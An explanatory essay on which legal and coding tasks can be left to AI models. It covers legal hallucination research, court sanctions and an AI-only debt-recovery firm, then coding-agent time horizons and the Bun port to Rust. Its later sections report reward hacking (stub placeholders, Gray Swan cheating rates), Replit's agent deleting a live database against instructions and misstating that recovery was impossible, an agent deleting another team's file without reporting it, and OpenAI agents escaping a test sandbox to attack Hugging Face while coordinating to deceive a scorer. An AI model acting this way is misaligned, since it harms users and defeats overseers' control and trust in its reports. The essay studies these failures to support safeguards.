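Utah limits its AI system according to the drug involved. A law firm might do better to sort its tasks by how someone would discover a mistake, because some legal errors take a minute to find and others may never be found. Suppose a small firm has a model draft a brief, a written argument for a court. The work could go wrong in at least four ways.

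| Error | How to find it | If nobody finds it in time |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | Look up the citation | The court may reject the argument and fine the lawyer |
| A real case, misdescribed | Read the case and compare it with the brief | The court may rely on a false account of the law |
| A missed authority, such as a recent case that helps the client | Repeat the research | The client may lose without knowing why |
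| A missed deadline | Check the date before it passes | The client may lose the right to sue or appeal |

Looking up a citation in a database exposes an invented case, but not a false description of a real one. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained false quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

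A model may describe a legal authority accurately and still be wrong to rely on it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority has to support the claim in the court, on the date and at the stage of the case in which it is used. A dissenting opinion and a statute might contain the same sentence, but only the statute binds the court.

A relevant authority that the model missed is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. A missed deadline is easy to prevent but often impossible to repair, so the firm should have ordinary software calculate deadlines from dates a person has confirmed.

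Software can do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find errors planted in excerpts from appellate briefs. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the invented cases and 83.2% of the misdescribed ones, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because many page numbers are available only through commercial databases. Overall, it found 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were false. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, so a larger share of warnings would be false in ordinary briefs, which have fewer errors. The test did not cover relevant authorities that a brief had failed to cite.

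### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal databases have tried to prevent such errors with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Some advertised the results as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by a Stanford-led team of Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested that claim.

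The team assembled 202 questions. It took 40 word for word from existing sets and wrote or adapted the rest. It registered the questions in advance, so it could not choose them after seeing how the tools performed. Some were general questions of law, and others concerned a particular place or time, concerned simple facts, or contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the team put the questions to three products and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for a correct statement. The last column below is approximate and is calculated from the other figures.

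| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave fewer complete answers, so a lawyer who received one was more than twice as likely to be misled.

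Many of the errors involved real cases. When the team asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated the opposite of what a court had held. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because users can notice them only by opening the source and understanding it.

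### What later tests add

These results are now out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the test and the models behind such tools have improved greatly. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a later evaluation published in October 2025, tested ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers working without generative AI on about 200 research questions from US law firms. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%.

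ChatGPT and the specialist products both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the specialist products scored six points higher for their sources. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types and gave fewer answers that scored zero, so a firm that worries most about complete failures might still prefer a lawyer for some research.

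The evaluation can't show whether the products in the Stanford test have improved, because the market leaders were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication. Its scores are averages that include partial credit, so they can't be read as error rates. But the lawyers averaged 69%, a reminder that people doing this work without the model also make mistakes.

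Progress on invented cases has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if it matched no real case or paired a real citation with the wrong name. The false share fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate, and about 74% at the 6.57% rate.

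A model may also choose a wrong authority when it can't find the right one. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several summaries described the case the passage cited. The right answer to 1,670 of the 5,314 questions was "none of these". Six general-purpose models still picked a summary in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also wrongly declined to pick a summary in 26% of the questions where one was correct. The best general-purpose model's wrong citations fell by half when its choices were accepted only if a second model agreed.

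Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues tested the default models in the free version of ChatGPT, and Demir mostly used inexpensive models on low reasoning settings. A firm that uses a newer model should expect better results but would need to measure them.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 on November 23. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

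The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms dominate the profession, so this does not prove that they are more careless. Large firms make these mistakes too. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that a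 rival, Pinsent Masons, misled England's High Court with the results of an AI search and then referred itself to its regulator.

Courts have responded with anything from a warning to a suspension. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. In one case, a federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction than $2,500 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Responses to people without lawyers have also varied widely. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes three state appeals in which one court dismissed the action, another awarded thousands of dollars in legal fees and a third gave a warning.

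Some courts and regulators are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment in one state that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that some courts prohibit AI altogether. Verification requirements address invented and misdescribed cases but do little about missed authorities, because they cover only the authorities a filing cites.

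### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI, so the 2,334 cases don't give an error rate. The share of those filings that led to an entry in the database would be about 1.2% if there were 200,000 filings, and about 0.12% if there were 2 million.

Even that figure would not measure how often models err, because the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before filing. It also counts a filing with one false citation the same as a filing with 30, and it overrepresents errors that are easy to find. Demir reports that 933 of 2,203 entries involved a real authority that did not support the claim. The proportion among all errors could be much higher, since a busy opponent is more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one that doesn't support the claim. An authority that the model failed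 to mention would hardly ever produce an entry.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The decline is evidence against the argument Liu and colleagues made in June that the problem would not correct itself. But judges may have stopped writing about every incident, and the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

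### A law firm with a short list of tasks

Garfield.Law avoids some of these errors by doing a narrower job. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized it in 2025 as the first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how it works:

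1. The client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract.
2. The system checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debtor appears to be solvent.
3. It drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50, and the client checks the facts before it goes out.
4. It reads the debtor's reply, asks the client for any missing information and drafts a response.
5. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can start a court claim, answer a defense and prepare the documents for trial.

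Each of the limits on the system deals with some errors and leaves others.

| Limit | Errors it prevents or reduces | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot propose case law | Invented and misdescribed cases | A missed case that would have helped the client |
| It handles only debts of up to £10,000 | Very large losses and unfamiliar kinds of claim | A lost debt, or a counterclaim that the client has to pay |
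| The client approves every step | Unwanted steps, and facts the client knows are wrong | Legal mistakes the client can't recognize, and facts the client has wrong |
| The system checks the time limit for suing | Claims that start too late | A wrong date in the client's documents, or a missed deadline later in the case |
| Named solicitors are accountable, and the firm has insurance | None directly, but the firm has a strong reason to check its work | All of the above, with a better chance of compensation |

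The ban on case law removes a task that models have done badly. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested older models and found that 66.9% of their references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. The drawback of the ban is that even a dispute over a small debt can raise a question that an earlier case would answer.

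Client approval is least reliable as a check on the model's errors where the client most needs help. Suppose a plumber uses the system to claim £3,000 from a café, and the owner replies that the plumber left the job half done. If the system treats this as an excuse and misses that it could be a good legal defense, the plumber may go to court and lose. He would have approved every letter without being able to recognize the mistake.

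A lawyer might recognize it. Philip Young, Garfield's cofounder and an experienced litigator, told the Law Society Gazette in 2025 that he was personally checking everything the system produced, but that this would not be viable if the business grew. He planned to switch to checking a sample chosen by risk. The plumber's protection would then depend on whether the firm has a lawyer check cases with disputed invoices.

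### The first reported win

In June 2026, a freelance consultant who used Garfield won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court in London. According to Slaughter and May, the system prepared the claim, the response to the defense and counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial documents. Shortly before the trial, Garfield hired a human barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that both sides had barristers at the three-hour hearing and that the court dismissed the counterclaim.

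The case shows that the system's documents can support a contested claim through to trial, but it is very little evidence of how often they will. A service that lost 95% of its trials would still have a 5% chance of winning any given one, and a firm is more likely to publicize a win than a loss. The dispute depended on an oral agreement, so Li's advocacy and the witnesses' evidence may have mattered more than the drafting. A good claim can also win with bad documents. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers have won despite hallucinated citations because they were right on the merits.

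We could learn more from Garfield's other claims. Slaughter and May reports that clients have started more than 600 claims and that Garfield has recovered or resolved over £500,000. We can't tell from those totals how many claims failed or why. If an independent lawyer examined 600 completed claims and found no missed deadlines, the rate of missed deadlines would probably be below 0.5%, by the rule of three. The lawyer could also count wrong facts and missed defenses, which matter more here than invented cases.

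### Access to justice

The main argument for trusting a model with such tasks is that many clients would otherwise get no legal help. Young had the idea for Garfield after hearing that his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber, usually wrote off customers' unpaid bills because recovering them cost too much. The Law Society of Scotland notes that Lord Justice Birss, a senior English judge, has described technology of this kind as central to access to justice.

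Suppose, using invented figures, that each client is owed £1,000, a properly prepared claim succeeds 60% of the time, and the system ruins one claim in ten. Clients would recover £540 each on average, before fees, instead of nothing. Now suppose that one claim in ten also draws a £5,000 counterclaim, which the client loses only if the system makes a mistake. The average falls only to £490, but one client in 100 loses £5,000 while trying to recover £1,000. Garfield could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of that risk by having a solicitor review every case with a counterclaim.

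The debtor's interests matter too. If a client forgets that a customer has already paid, and the customer has moved and never sees the letters, a court may order the customer to pay without hearing from them. The client's approval does not prevent this, because the client made the mistake. Young argues that Garfield benefits defendants because they receive properly presented claims, which is plausible for those who reply.

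The number of people who reach a court can be a misleading measure of whether general-purpose chatbots improve access to justice. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that the share of US federal filings from people without lawyers has roughly doubled since the release of ChatGPT. Some research finds that AI has little effect on their results, and other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. AI is not necessarily to blame for these outcomes, because people who could not afford to sue before may have weaker cases.

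People without legal training may also ask the wrong question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken belief about the law and base its answer on that belief. In the Stanford test, the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which is somewhat reassuring. But there were only 22 such questions, and the grading was more lenient, because a tool got credit for replying that it had found no relevant sources.

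Checking is also harder for these users. Liu and colleagues point out that Canada has a free database with nearly all recent court judgments, while people in the United States may need a commercial subscription to find a case. Better free access would make invented cases easier to catch, but a person without training would still struggle to tell whether a real case supports the argument. Garfield's clients don't face that problem with case law, and they have a regulated firm to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

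The SRA expects Garfield to be the first of many AI-driven firms, and Young has suggested that his firm might take on small housing disrepair claims next. Those claims would need separate testing. An invoice records much of what a court needs to know about a debt, but a tenant with a leaking roof may have to prove when the leak began, when the landlord learned of it and what damage it caused.

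## Which coding tasks can be left to a model?

A programmer can often find out within minutes that a model's work is wrong, but a lawyer usually can't. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many mistakes. Automatic tests run the code on examples with known results. Version control keeps every earlier version, so a programmer can go back to one that worked. Coding can therefore tolerate far more errors than most legal or medical work, as long as each change goes through these checks before it affects anyone.

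Suppose the furniture shop gives three jobs to a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands. The first is to change how the website sorts desks. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code that customers don't see until someone merges it into the main version. The second is a database migration, which reorganizes the database to split each customer's address into several fields. The third is to free up space on the live server with a command that deletes old files.

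The table applies the earlier formula for the highest tolerable error rate, using invented figures. A correct result is worth $50, discarding a bad one costs $10, and checking costs $5 for the first two jobs.

| | Change on a branch | Database migration | Command on a live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can catch an error first | Compiler, tests and a reviewer | A rehearsal on a copy of the database | Nothing, if the agent acts alone |
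| How to undo an error | Restore the old version | Restore a backup and lose newer orders | Sometimes impossible |
| Chance of catching an error | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Loss from an uncaught error | $500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Highest tolerable error rate** | **53%** | **4.2%** | **0.5%** |

An agent that fails half the time could write code on a branch for the shop, but it would be a very bad choice for the live server.

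A branch protects customers only until the merge. If the new code exposes their addresses for a week, restoring the old version does not make the addresses private again. An agent can do damage even before the merge if it runs its tests with a password for the live database.

### Time horizons and reliability

The best-known measure of what coding agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator calculates it:

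1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

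A company that wants to leave a model alone with a task needs it to succeed much more than half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives both figures for GPT-5: 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50%, but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's type of curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

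Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for GPT-5 imply that b is about 0.81. The table extends that curve to other success rates, then applies the same shape to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
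| 90% | About 9 minutes | About 1.8 hours |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | About 44 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

Only the first two figures for GPT-5 and the 27 hours are METR's estimates, and the rest are rough guides. On this curve, the shop could give the stronger model a job on a branch that would take a person 27 hours, a migration that would take a person about 35 minutes, or a live command that a person could work out in two or three minutes.

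The lower rows are the least certain. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve's shape is also in some doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A smooth curve could therefore be wrong about the short tasks for which a company most needs high reliability.

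Even the 50% figures are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon.

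A horizon also averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The shop can safely hand over longer jobs than the curve suggests if it can find out which kinds of task the model always succeeds on, but it has to test each kind separately to do so.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

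METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. Real jobs usually depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do.

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, may also reject code that passes its tests. The code might duplicate an existing function or be too tangled to change safely later. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

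Newer models still fall short of this broader standard. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, which were not specifically about code. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November update also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

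OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would trust its agents too little with training-run checks and far too much with complex inference tasks.

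Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task agents can complete in real work. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but the ratios Naam gives from internal company data imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement. Naam also acknowledges that some of the requests may have been impossible for anyone to complete, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are.

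The OpenAI figures suggest that success falls slowly as real tasks get longer. Agents finish about four in five tasks that take 12 minutes and nearly half of those that take a few hours. Splitting a long job into short ones may therefore help less than a manager would expect, unless something checks each piece.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Strong checks can make it acceptable to leave even a very large task to a model. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days from start to merge. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code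 well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the model's success.

He did not simply ask for a translation and hope. The work had several stages:

1. Sumner and the model spent about three hours writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust.
2. They tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
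3. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.
4. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of work.
5. The agents fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

The reviewing copies were given the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

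The test suite mattered most. Programmers had written it before the port, in a language that worked with either version of Bun, so the agents did not have to decide what counted as success. On one Linux system, it made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents skipped or deleted none of the tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

Sumner also released the port in stages. After the merge, users could try it in a preview version while the old version remained available. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the port on June 17.

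### What the tests missed

By July 8, less than two months after the merge, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port introduced, and the team had fixed all of them. That is about one known fault per 28,000 lines of the original. More may have appeared since.

The rule of three does not apply to the 1.4 million checks, because they are not independent trials and the agents kept changing the code until every check passed. The clean result is therefore weak evidence about anything the suite did not cover.

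One of the 19 faults involved a line of code inside an internal check. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so automatic page updates worked in the developers' version but failed in some cases in the released one. In another, the model left in a temporary number that lowered the limit on long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. A third fault only added a stray letter to package names on the screen.

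Tests are particularly weak at finding security flaws, because most tests check that permitted actions work. The shop's tests might confirm that a customer can see her own order without checking whether she can see another customer's. After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read files, which means running them on huge numbers of unusual inputs. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, though some of the flaws they address may have come from the original code.

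The old version of Bun had faults too. The first Rust release fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, many of the kind that Rust's rules are designed to prevent. The port was probably worthwhile for Bun.

Most coding jobs do not come with an old program that shows the right behavior. If the shop asks for a new refund feature, someone has to write new tests. If the agent writes both the feature and the tests on the mistaken assumption that customers have 60 days to return a desk, the tests will pass despite the mistake. An employee should at least write down the expected results for the most important cases.

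### When an agent aims to pass the test

A test is a weaker check when the agent tries to satisfy the test instead of the user. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a mild case during the Bun port, Sumner wanted every part of the code to compile, and the agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that had errors. The code then compiled but didn't do its job. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

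In December 2026, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

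As an invented example, suppose honest mistakes spoil 50 of every 1,000 changes and the shop's tests catch 95% of those bad changes. Suppose also that the agent cheats as often as it did in Gray Swan's scenarios, and that every cheat produces a bad change that passes the tests.

| Model | Cheating rate | Bad changes that pass, per 1,000 | Share of bad changes the tests catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | About 11 | 82% |
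| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | About 44 | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | About 83 | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | About 512 | 8% |

Without cheating, only two or three bad changes would pass. Even a cheating rate of 4.1% makes the same tests far less useful. The shop shouldn't read the figures as predictions, because its own tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat. The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% too, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

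How people describe the task may matter as much as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A company that runs many agents on one project should therefore refuse to merge a cheat and also remove it from the agents' shared records.

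Cheating also complicates the evidence used to choose a model. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved benchmark tasks with information they were not supposed to have. METR has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores before it publishes a time horizon.

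The shop can make its tests harder to game by hiding some of them from the agent and not letting it edit the others. A reviewer should also read the change, particularly any part that treats a test case differently from other inputs. But in the programming experiment described earlier, participants fixed only 39% of the defects that had passed the automatic checks.

### Damage outside the branch

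The worst incidents have happened when agents had access to live systems. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he later did. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a protection that does not depend on whether the agent follows instructions.

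One of Gray Swan's scenarios closely resembles the shop's third job. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test's isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

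*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of smaller incidents. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorized access, and rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports and, like the count of invented legal cases, they do not give an error rate.

### Limiting what an agent can do

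The Bun port shows why agents need technical limits as well as instructions. Two minutes into the main translation, agents began running version-control commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Sumner told them to stop using those commands, then divided them among four separate working copies of the code. Some of Bun's tests deliberately exhaust a computer's resources. For these he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit the agents' memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

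The shop can apply the same approach to its three jobs. For the website, the agent could work on a separate computer with a list of allowed commands and no live passwords, and a person could merge the result. For the migration, the agent could rehearse on a copy of the database with customers' details removed. An employee would compare the number of records before and after, then back up the database and run the real migration at a quiet hour. For the live server, the agent could be allowed to list old files but not delete them. An employee could then move the files to a holding area for a month before deleting them.

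Approval is harder to arrange when an agent takes many small actions. Suppose it takes 1,000 a day, of which 10 could do lasting damage. An employee who spends ten seconds approving each action would need almost three hours a day, and she may stop paying attention because 99% of them are harmless.

A classifier can decide which actions need her approval. If it flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones (again, invented figures), the employee sees about 29 requests a day, nine of them dangerous, so she has good reason to look closely. But one dangerous action a day still goes ahead without her approval.

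That might be acceptable for actions the shop can undo, but not for deleting customer records. If the shop withdraws the permissions needed for eight of the ten dangerous actions, only two remain for the classifier to catch, and it misses about one every five days. The shop should use planted examples to measure how often the classifier misses, as it does for human reviewers, and repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool.
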